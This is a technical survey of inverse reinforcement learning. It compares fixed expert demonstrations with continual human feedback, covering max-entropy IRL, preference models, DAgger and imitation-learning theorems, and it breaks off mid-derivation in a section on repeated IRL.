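# Continual human feedback versus fixed expert demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning

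## Learning what people want from demonstrations or from continuing feedback

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person wants from how they behave. Researchers first posed it for recorded demonstrations, where experts do a task and a program looks for goals that would explain what they did. A learner can also gather evidence while it learns by showing people its current behavior and letting them judge it, correct it or take over. This continuing feedback addresses the learner's behavior as it changes, while a set of recorded demonstrations stays fixed.

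The difference matters most when nobody can do the task. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that a program moves by setting the torque at each joint many times a second. No person can steer those joints through a backflip, so there is no expert to record. But almost anyone can watch two short clips and tell which one looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Hopper to do a backflip and land upright using 900 of these judgments, which they supplied themselves in under an hour.

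Hopper's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into torques. A trajectory is a run of states and actions, such as two seconds of hopping. A reward function scores states, actions or whole trajectories by how much the person wants them. Nobody had written one for the backflip, and doing so seems hard, so Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network, called the reward model, to estimate it from the judgments. The policy then improved by ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a higher score. The reward model supplied the scores. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the person making the judgments to a sports coach, whose comments help even though the coach usually can't perform at the athlete's level.

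### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives the standard statement of IRL. It uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most reward. IRL starts with a policy, or a sample of trajectories from it, and looks for a reward function under which that policy is optimal.

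Behavior cloning skips the reward and copies the expert's actions directly. Ng and Russell want the reward because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. For example, a driver's trade-off between speed and safety still applies on a new street, where the steering angles from the previous street are of little use.

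The trouble is that behavior doesn't single out a reward. Label the actions so that the expert takes action $a_1$ in every state. The expert's policy is then optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ holds the transition probabilities under action $a$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later reward count for less. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state to someone who keeps acting as the expert does. So the inequality only requires that the expert's action lead to states whose average value is at least as high as under any other action.

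Setting every reward to zero makes the expert's actions optimal, whatever the expert did. Doubling every reward in a solution gives another solution, and so does adding ten to each, since that raises all the values equally and leaves the differences between actions unchanged. Rewards that differ in less trivial ways can also fit the same behaviour. A commuter who always takes the motorway may like speed or may dislike traffic lights, and the recordings fit both explanations until the commuter has to choose between a fast road with traffic lights and a slower one without them.

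Many reward functions can explain the same expert behavior, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. They chose, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the expert's action better than the next best by a wide margin, with a penalty that keeps the rewards small and mostly zero. Linear programming solves this efficiently, but the preference for wide margins and small rewards isn't based on evidence about what the expert wants. More evidence from the expert might help, and later theorems show when further interaction with the expert narrows the set of possible rewards.

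### Maximum-entropy IRL

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) dropped the assumption that the expert is optimal and instead modeled how likely the expert is to take each path. They described a path $\zeta$ by its feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns, and took its reward to be a weighted sum of those counts, $\theta^\top f_\zeta$. They then required the learner's average feature counts to match the expert's. If the true reward is such a weighted sum, a learner that matches the expert's averages does as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are.

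Many distributions over paths pass that test. The principle of maximum entropy picks the one that is most spread out, which commits to nothing beyond the match itself. It has the form

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta^\top f_{\zeta'}}$$

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. To fit the weights, the algorithm raises the probability of the demonstrated paths. The direction of each step is the expert's average feature counts minus the learner's own:

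$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

If the learner's routes contain more left turns than the expert's, the weight on left turns goes down. The all-zero reward is no longer a trivial solution, because it makes every path equally likely and so fits the demonstrations poorly unless the expert moved at random. The reward is still ambiguous, because adding the same amount to every path's reward cancels against $Z$, and weight can shift between two features that always occur together without changing the path probabilities.

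A small example in the same paper shows the formula's advantage. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A rival model that assigns probabilities junction by junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, only because of where the roads fork. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

Ziebart and colleagues also tested their method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. On 7,403 test trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 77.7% for the best junction-by-junction variant and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The advantage was larger in the predicted probabilities, with a typical real route nearly three times as likely under their method as under the junction-by-junction model. A later version,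 maximum causal entropy IRL, correctly handles actions with random outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### The noisily rational person

The same exponential appears if one starts from a model of the person. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$. Each option corresponds to some robot behavior $\psi(c)$, and the person picks better options more often, without always picking the best:

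$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost never misses the best option. If $C$ contains every possible trajectory, $\beta$ is 1 and the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is Ziebart's formula. If $C$ contains two clips with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, only two terms remain below the line, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{\beta r_1}$ leaves

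$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta r_1}}{e^{\beta r_1} + e^{\beta r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Christiano and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and sum the predicted reward over each clip.

Suppose Hopper gets halfway round in one clip, which deserves a reward of 2, and topples over in another, which deserves 1. With $\beta = 1$ the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, so people should prefer the half-turn 73 times in 100. The learner works backwards from the votes. The logarithm of 73/27 is close to 1, so it estimates that the half-turn is worth about one unit more. Rewards of 12 and 11 would produce the same votes, as would rewards of 1 and 0.5 with a more reliable person whose $\beta$ is 2. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point or scale of the reward, and in practice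 the modeler fixes both by convention. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that the best-fitting reward becomes unique once the reward of one reference option is known.

The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived from different assumptions about why people's choices are noisy. Zeng and colleagues assume that a person perceives each option's reward plus a random disturbance and picks whichever looks larger. This yields the formula exactly if the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Jeon and colleagues instead assume that a person settles for an option that is good enough on average. Under both assumptions, errors should vanish as the gap between the options grows, but real raters still make them because they get distracted or press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues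 therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which keeps the predicted preference from ever exceeding 95%. This accounts for carelessness but not for a person who errs in a consistent direction, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### Whether comparisons count as IRL

On this account, learning from comparisons resembles IRL with fewer options to choose from. The learner observes a choice, assumes that a hidden reward explains it, and searches for the reward that makes the choice likely. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, take this view of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. They extend it to direct preference optimization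 (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. They write that both "can be viewed as IRL methods".

Common usage is narrower. Jeon and colleagues note that IRL usually means learning from demonstrations, and even Sun and van der Schaar use that sense in their table of the field, which lists inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based learning on separate rows. Christiano and colleagues present their method as an alternative to IRL for tasks that people can't demonstrate, but they also describe it as an instance of *cooperative* IRL, a game in which a robot tries to maximize a human's reward function. In their version, the human can only state preferences.

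Much of the disagreement is over what "IRL" means, but demonstrations and comparisons also differ in what they reveal. A demonstrator has to find good behavior among everything that is possible, so a single demonstration rules out many possible rewards. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that walks to a goal past a rug. A comparison of two paths that both reach the goal shows whether the person minds the rug, but nothing about the goal. One demonstration gives evidence about the rug, the dirt and the goal together, because the paths the person didn't choose include some that never reach the goal. However, the learner has to guess which alternatives the demonstrator had in mind, and a wrong guess distorts the reward it infers. In a comparison, the learner knows which alternatives the person was shown. The broad sense of IRL is more useful for weighing fixed evidence against continuing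 evidence, since the reward to infer stays the same and only the evidence varies.

### Forms of feedback

Demonstrations and comparisons are two of several ways a person can teach a learner what they want. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) illustrates most of them with a tennis lesson, in which the teacher shows the stroke, watches the student try it, shows what a better attempt would look like, suggests a different angle, and occasionally offers praise.

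- A demonstration requires the person to be able to do the task, with the robot's body or something close to it. In return the learner finds out that this trajectory is about as good as any the person could have produced.
- A correction changes what the learner is doing, for instance when someone pushes a robot arm away from a glass. The person needs to know only which way is better. The learner has to work out how far the push should spread along the rest of the motion, and then treats the altered motion as preferable to what other pushes would have produced.
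- An intervention requires someone to keep watch and act in time. Jeon and colleagues read a press of the off switch as a comparison: stopping here was better than carrying on. If the person takes the controls instead of stopping the machine, the learner also gets a short demonstration that starts from the trouble it had got itself into.
- Evaluative feedback is a rating of one piece of behavior, good or bad or a number. It is cheap to give and easy to misread. People tend to reward a robot for doing better than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues take a punishment to mean "worse than I expected" and not a fixed quantity of badness. On that reading the same clumsy hop could earn praise early in training and none later.
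- A comparison requires the person to watch two clips or read two responses and pick one. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds over each. A plain choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so the learner needs many of them.
- A written comment lets the person give reasons, and leaves the learner to work out which behavior the words cover. An instruction to keep out of the water is consistent with never moving at all, though a person who wanted that would have asked for it.

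Written comments are the newest of these kinds of feedback in language-model training, and some of the evidence on them involves no people. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment experiments, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, comments on the plans in place of a human expert.

One formula covers many of these forms of feedback, so a learner can combine them. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the learner multiplies their probabilities, and a comparison made in the tenth week updates the same estimate as a demonstration from the first day. But the forms concern different behavior. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, separate feedback on behavior the person has observed from feedback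 on behavior the person imagines, and put demonstrations in the second group. A rating or a correction concerns something the learner did, while a demonstration concerns what somebody else would do, in situations the learner may never encounter. The learner may also encounter quite different situations.

### Three meanings of "online"

Writers often call the continuing approach "online", but they use the word for at least three things. It can mean on-policy sampling, in which the learner trains on behavior generated by its current policy, regardless of who or what scores it. It can mean fresh labels, which are new human judgments of that behavior. It can also mean that the reward model keeps changing while the policy trains.

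New responses from the policy are often confused with new feedback from people. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) classes RLHF as online because it counts a method as online if it collects responses and feedback during training. But in the one-shot pipeline that Sun and van der Schaar describe, people compare responses once, a reward model is trained on those comparisons and then frozen, and the policy is trained only after that. The policy generates new responses throughout its training, but the frozen model scores all of them and no person sees any. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that even methods that repeatedly collect new comparisons are "only partially online", since the data arrive in batches after each model update and may include responses from other policies.

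| | Samples from the current policy | Gets new human judgments of that behavior | Updates the reward model as the policy trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL from fixed demonstrations | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-shot training from human comparisons | Yes | No | No |
| Continual feedback with a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As the row for standard IRL shows, the reward model responds to the learner's current behavior even though the demonstrations never change. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which starts with a random policy, runs it, re-estimates the reward from its behavior and the demonstrations, trains a new policy on that reward, and repeats. Ziebart's update rule has the same structure, with the expert's feature counts $\tilde f$ fixed and the learner's counts recomputed for each new set of weights. But the algorithm only compares the learner's behavior with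 the original demonstrations, so if those contain no icy roads, more rounds won't reveal how the expert would trade speed for grip.

Behavior cloning has none of the three, and neither does the original form of DPO, which fits the policy to a stored set of comparisons. The backflip system had all three running at once. The policy acted, people compared clips of what it had just done, and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far and gave the policy new scores.

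Continual feedback therefore differs from one-shot training in two columns of the table, the labels and the reward model, so a study that finds it works better has changed both at once. It differs from standard IRL only in the column for human judgments, but the form of feedback usually changes too, from demonstrations to comparisons or corrections, and some of any advantage may come from that.

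## Proofs about copying an expert: fixed against interactive demonstrations

In imitation learning, a learner tries to match an expert's performance by studying the expert's actions. Theorists have compared fixed and continuing feedback of the same form, with the expert supplying actions in both cases. With interactive demonstrations, the learner does the task and the expert names the right action in each situation the learner reaches. Most of the theorems concern behavior cloning and interactive versions of it.

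### Compounding error

Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of an expert driver, and nearly all the camera images come from the middle of the road. If the program steers slightly wrong, the car drifts toward the edge, where the view differs from those in the recordings. The program's next prediction is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. Researchers call this buildup of mistakes compounding error. Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but a cloned policy's actions determine its next inputs.

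Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Let a task last $T$ steps (its horizon), with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the learner can make a mistake at any of the $T$ steps, and the other because a learner that has gone off course may incur the full loss on every remaining step.

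This bound is tight up to a constant factor. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, each from the item before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last prediction, so an error carries forward until another error cancels it. With a 1% error rate in training, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 predictions, compared with one if every prediction started from a correct item. For small $\epsilon$, the number of mistakes in this example grows in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$.

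It is still a worst case. In the same paper's test on handwritten words, each guess affects the next only through one feature, the previous letter. Plain supervised training got 83.6% of characters right, and the paper's interactive method got 85.5%.

### DAgger

That method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the expert's labels in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
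2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The learner adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The labels in step 3 are added to the data but don't change the run, so the car still leaves the road if the learner steers it off. The expert can share control in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach. Roboticists later adapted the method so that a person takes over the controls instead of labeling states afterwards.

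To see what the labels buy, imagine that the learner runs for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the task. Compare this with a run in which the learner keeps control for one step more. The two runs differ in a single decision. If the learner and the expert agree on it, nothing changes, and if they disagree, the extra cost is that of one wrong action with an expert there to clean up afterwards. Let $u$ be the largest such cost:

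$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$$

Here $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the expert act from then on. Adding up the $T$ comparisons gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the rate of disagreement on the states that the *learner* visits. Later papers call a problem recoverable when $u$ is small. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, $u$ stays roughly constant however long the task is.

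With $T = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $u = 1$, the bound for cloning allows an extra cost of 100, which guarantees nothing because no policy can have a total cost above 100. The interactive bound allows an extra cost of 1. This comparison favors DAgger a little, because the two error rates are measured on different states, and a learner that errs on 1% of the expert's states may err more often on the states it reaches itself. If one mistake can be fatal, as on a cliff road, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and both bounds are then 100.

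DAgger also has to find a policy with a low error rate on the states that policy itself reaches, and those states change every time the policy does. Ross and colleagues treat each round as a new test on the states the latest policy reached. A learning procedure has "no regret" if its average score over many such tests approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property for a common class of loss functions. So if some policy could do well on all the accumulated data, at least one policy in the sequence does nearly as well on the states it reaches itself. The theorem adds a constant to the bound and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

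Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A human expert supplied the correct joystick position for each game image, about 1,000 per lap, and each round of training used one lap. The cloned policy didn't improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were very similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

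In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away and so never showed how to get free. DAgger's policy covered an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300, when the planner shared control in the early rounds, and 2,980 when it didn't. Both experiments demonstrate the mechanism convincingly, though the learners were simple linear models that probably couldn't represent their experts exactly.

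### Cloning with logarithmic loss

For over a decade the usual reading of these theorems was that cloning scales with the square of the horizon and interaction brings this down to a linear rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from the analysis and the choice of loss. Their learner is ordinary behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models. At each recorded step the policy pays $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and is one of the candidate policies in a finite set $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

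$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ is reward instead of cost, $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, and $R$ is the most reward one trajectory can earn. The horizon $T$ affects the formula only through $R$. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$, so a task twice as long needs twice as many recordings for the same guarantee. It needed four times as many under the older analysis, which had an additional factor of $T$.

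The proof bounds the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during an episode. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. The learner loses no reward in an episode without disagreement, and at most $R$ in any other. Minimizing the log loss reduces the chance of any disagreement to the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the episode is. The $T^2\epsilon$ theorem remains true, but it assumes only a low error rate per step, which is a weaker condition than a low chance of any error in the whole episode.

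In a companion result, Foster and colleagues construct, for every $T$ and $n$, a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every learner falls short of the expert by at least a constant times $T/n$. The bound applies even to learners that query the expert as they go, and even though $u = 1$, the case that should suit DAgger best. So no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning across all problems of this kind.

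In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall didn't grow with the horizon once they had scaled the rewards to keep the maximum total fixed. The shortfall did grow in a bracket-matching task, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex policy. The experts in the walking and Atari tests were trained networks, and the learners had the same architecture.

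That choice of architecture matters because the theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the learner's set of policies contains the expert's. A robot that sees through one camera may have no policy that matches a person with a fuller view of the room. In that case, the ordinary guarantee for cloning gets an error term that grows with $RT$, although a stricter measure of the mismatch removes the extra factor of $T$.

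The linear rate also requires the policy to share its parameters across time steps, as nearly all neural-network policies do. If a learner fits a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the bound for cloning becomes quadratic again. DAgger then has an advantage on recoverable problems.

An expert who chooses at random among actions is harder to copy, whether the demonstrations are fixed or interactive. The shortfall then shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and when every step carries reward, the number of trajectories needed grows with $T^2$ in the worst case. That growth is linear in $T$ again if no single action, good or bad, changes the expected total reward much.

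### Where interaction still helps

Foster and colleagues expected interaction to help in practice, for reasons that have little to do with the horizon. They built examples of three such reasons, two of which they call "somewhat contrived". In one of those two, the expert's first move is very complicated and the second is simple. A learner with only recordings has to imitate the first move well, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn how to correct it on the second. In the other, the learner can deliberately visit a state that the expert never enters and that reveals which policy the expert is following. DAgger doesn't exploit such a state because it never seeks one out.

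The remaining example, *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014), uses a richer kind of feedback. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Once a car has driven straight off a cliff, the expert's advice is to keep going straight, which is easy to copy, so DAgger could in principle settle on driving off the cliff. The paper's algorithm, AggreVaTe, instead runs the learner up to a random moment, tries an action, hands control to the expert, and records the total cost of the rest of the run. The learner then picks actions that leave the expert in a good position. This can backfire when the expert is much better than any policy the learner could have. If an expert can safely take a narrow road between two cliffs, AggreVaTe will favor that road even for a learner that is bound to fall off it, and will ignore a longer route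 the learner could manage.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turned the point about representation into a general result. Their learner doesn't need a model that can represent the expert's policy. It needs one that can represent the expert's value function, meaning the expected total reward from taking each action and then following the expert. This can be far simpler, since it leaves out how the expert chooses among equally good actions. Their results for tasks of more than one step, on whether a learner can succeed with a reasonable amount of data, are as follows:

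| What the learner's model can represent | Fixed demonstrations | Interactive demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function only | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |

The first row matters for IRL because even a learner with the exact reward can need a great deal of data. The reward specifies which states are good, but not which actions lead to them.

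Their algorithm, OVI, learns one time step at a time. It runs its current policy up to that step and asks the expert what to do. It then searches the allowed value functions for the one that scores the expert's actions furthest above its own, shifts its policy toward actions that function scores highly, and repeats. In four simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues gave the expert a network 64 units wide and shrank the learner's from 64 units to 2. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full width but got worse as the network shrank, while OVI still performed well at the smallest width. DAgger also asks the expert about the learner's own states, so those queries weren't enough in these tasks, and the gain came from combining them with a different target. OVI's guarantee requires many expert queries, though. Halving the tolerated shortfall multiplies the number of queries by 16 in the basic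 version and by 4 in a refined one.

The comparison also depends on how one measures the expert's time. Foster and colleagues count trajectories, and a fully labeled interactive trajectory takes $T$ labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states instead. Their learner runs its policy, asks the expert to label one state from the run, and updates immediately. If an interactive label takes $C$ times as much of the expert's time as a recorded one, this method has a better guarantee than learning from recorded demonstrations whenever $C$ is well below $R/u$. That threshold is 100 for a 100-step task that earns up to 1 per step, with $u = 1$. The theorem assumes a deterministic expert that the learner can represent, so interaction has an advantage under conditions close to those in which Foster and colleagues found none.

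Li and Zhang's simulations showed a smaller advantage for interaction. On several of the four robot-control tasks, the interactive learner matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, and the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The experts were again trained networks, which can label an isolated state as easily as any other, while a person may find that harder than driving a lap.

They also give a reason to use both kinds of data. Their example is a road along a cliff, with a safe slope beside it and a rest area below. An interactive learner that starts from nothing keeps falling off the cliff before it reaches other states worth asking about. A cloned policy can handle the cliff edge, but it gets stuck if it strays into the rest area, because the expert never went there. A learner with enough recordings to cover the cliff edge needs to ask only a few questions about the rest area.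 In this example, combining the two sources reaches the expert's level with much less total expert effort than either source alone.

### Noisy experts and continuous actions

The log-loss theorem compares the learner with the recorded expert, including the expert's slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert who slips with probability $\eta$ at each step, and ask the learner to match what the expert would achieve without slipping. With $\eta = 0.1$, only about one recording in 38,000 has no slips in 100 steps. The number of recordings that cloning needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the horizon $T$, and going from 100 steps to 200 multiplies it by about 38,000. When the learner is in control, a slip by the expert makes one label wrong but doesn't affect the states that follow. The number of rounds in their interactive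 guarantee grows with $T^2$, so the same change multiplies it by 4.

In one of the paper's experiments, a small language model was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by a teacher model with a 20% chance of error per token. After its first error, the teacher produced only noise. The student learned nothing from over a million interactions with the teacher, whether it was trained by cloning or by standard on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher scores it. It reached perfect accuracy with the paper's variant of distillation, in which the student always writes its most likely token instead of sampling. As with OVI, whether interaction helped depended on the details of the interactive method.

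The theorems about counting disagreements assume that a learner can match the expert's action exactly. A robot that chooses forces or angles essentially never does, because these actions are continuous. Its learned steering angle may be off by only a thousandth of a degree each time, which is an excellent fit, but every action would still count as a disagreement.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that such small errors can grow exponentially, even when disturbances to the system die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In their worst case, running any smooth, deterministic learned policy over $T$ steps gives an error of at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000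 over 200. The errors grow because the learner can't tell from the recordings which of two systems it faces. Each system's expert keeps it stable but would destabilize the other, so any policy that imitates well on the recorded states risks destabilizing one of them. The result covers any method that uses only the recordings, including IRL if the learner can't try out its policy in the environment.

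Such a learner doesn't necessarily have to ask the expert more questions. The exponential growth in these stable systems depends on the learned policy being simple. Simchowitz and colleagues find that a learner can avoid it by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or by using policies with more complex randomness. Plain cloning also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two of these remedies. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also had continuous actions, and its performance didn't deteriorate over longer runs, so the worst case isn't typical. For systems that are unstable to begin with, however, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method restricted to recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

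### Tasks without an expert

All of these theorems measure success by the gap between the learner and an expert. Li and Zhang list this as a limitation of their own work, because the expert's performance caps what the learner can aim for. Unlike the fixed-demonstration theorems, the interactive ones also require the expert to give the right action in any state the learner reaches, including states a competent person would never have reached. Nobody could do that for the Hopper backflip, because they would have to look at the robot in mid-air and name the correct torque for each joint. Hopper learned from comparisons instead, and a proof about how much comparisons help has to measure progress by the reward they reveal.

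## Proofs about recovering the reward through repeated contact

A learner that knows a person's reward function can plan in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. Several theorems concern how much contact with the person the learner needs to recover that function. In some, it still learns from demonstrations, and in others it learns from comparisons.

### One person, many tasks

Many rewards can explain the same behavior, so watching a person in a single task, however long, can't identify which one is theirs. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that watching the same person across different tasks can. In their model, the person maximizes the sum $\theta_* + R$, where $\theta_*$ is an intrinsic reward that stays the same in every task and $R$ is a task-specific reward that the learner already knows. For a driver, $\theta_*$ covers things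 like courtesy to pedestrians, which is hard to write down, while $R$ might reward completing a parallel park. A car trained on $R$ alone might park neatly but block in the cars next to it.

Amin and colleagues call two rewards behaviorally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every possible task, whatever its transitions and task reward. They prove that this happens exactly when the two rewards differ by the same constant in every state. For any other pair, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, we can construct a task where the optimal policies differ by using $-\theta'$ as the task reward. Someone with reward $\theta'$ then gets a total of zero in every state and is indifferent between all policies, but for someone with reward $\theta$ at least two states have different totals. If the task offers a choice between staying in the worse of these states and moving to the better one, only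 the person with reward $\theta$ has a reason to move.

Doubling every unknown reward made no difference in Ng and Russell's version of the problem, but it does here, because the task reward has known units. A walker whose dislike of mud is worth −0.4 will cross a muddy field for a task reward of 0.6, but a walker whose dislike is worth −0.8 won't. A learner that has identified $\theta_*$ up to a constant therefore knows enough to act for the person in any new task.

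A learner that can choose the tasks can recover the reward quickly. Amin and colleagues fix the reward of one reference state at 0, which settles the additive constant that doesn't affect behavior, and assume that every other state's reward lies between −1 and 1. In each task the person can either stay in the starting state forever or move permanently to the reference state. Staying in state $s$ is worth $\theta_*(s) + R(s)$ and leaving is worth 0, so the person's choice shows whether $\theta_*(s)$ is above or below $-R(s)$. The learner sets $-R(s)$ to the middle of the range of values still possible for $\theta_*(s)$, so each choice halves that range.

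Suppose the true reward of a state is 0.3. In the first task $R$ is 0 and the person stays, so the reward is at least 0. In the second, $R$ is −0.5, the total is −0.2, and the person leaves, so the reward is between 0 and 0.5. In the third, $R$ is −0.25 and the person stays, so the reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten demonstrations narrow the interval from its original width of 2 to $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.002. The number of demonstrations needed grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, and each further decimal place requires three or four more.

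The number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states, but only because a "demonstration" here reveals the person's choice in every state. In a world with 1,000 states, ten demonstrations contain about 10,000 yes-or-no answers. The search also requires the person to choose perfectly, since one wrong answer permanently sends it into the wrong half. By the tenth task of the example, staying and leaving differ in value by about 0.001, and a noisily rational person with $\beta = 1$ would pick the better one 50.03% of the time. With real people, getting the last few decimal places right would take a great many repeated questions.

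### Tasks that arrive from outside

A system in use rarely designs its own tasks, so Amin and colleagues also let the tasks arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks. The learner proposes a policy for each task and the person checks it. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\epsilon$, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what the learner should have done. The learner tries to make few mistakes in total, however many tasks arrive.

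Their algorithm describes each policy by a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, such as the share of time it spends in each state or how much it collects of each feature. The policy's value is then $(\theta_* + R)^\top x$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in $d$ dimensions, that contains every reward it still considers possible, and it acts as if the center $c$ were the true one. Suppose the person objects to the learner's policy $x$ and demonstrates $x^*$. The person's policy is better under the true reward by more than $\epsilon$, but under the center the learner's policy looked at least as good:

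$$(\theta_* + R)^\top (x^* - x) > \epsilon, \qquad (c + R)^\top (x^* - x) \le 0$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the task reward:

$$(\theta_* - c)^\top (x^* - x) > \epsilon$$

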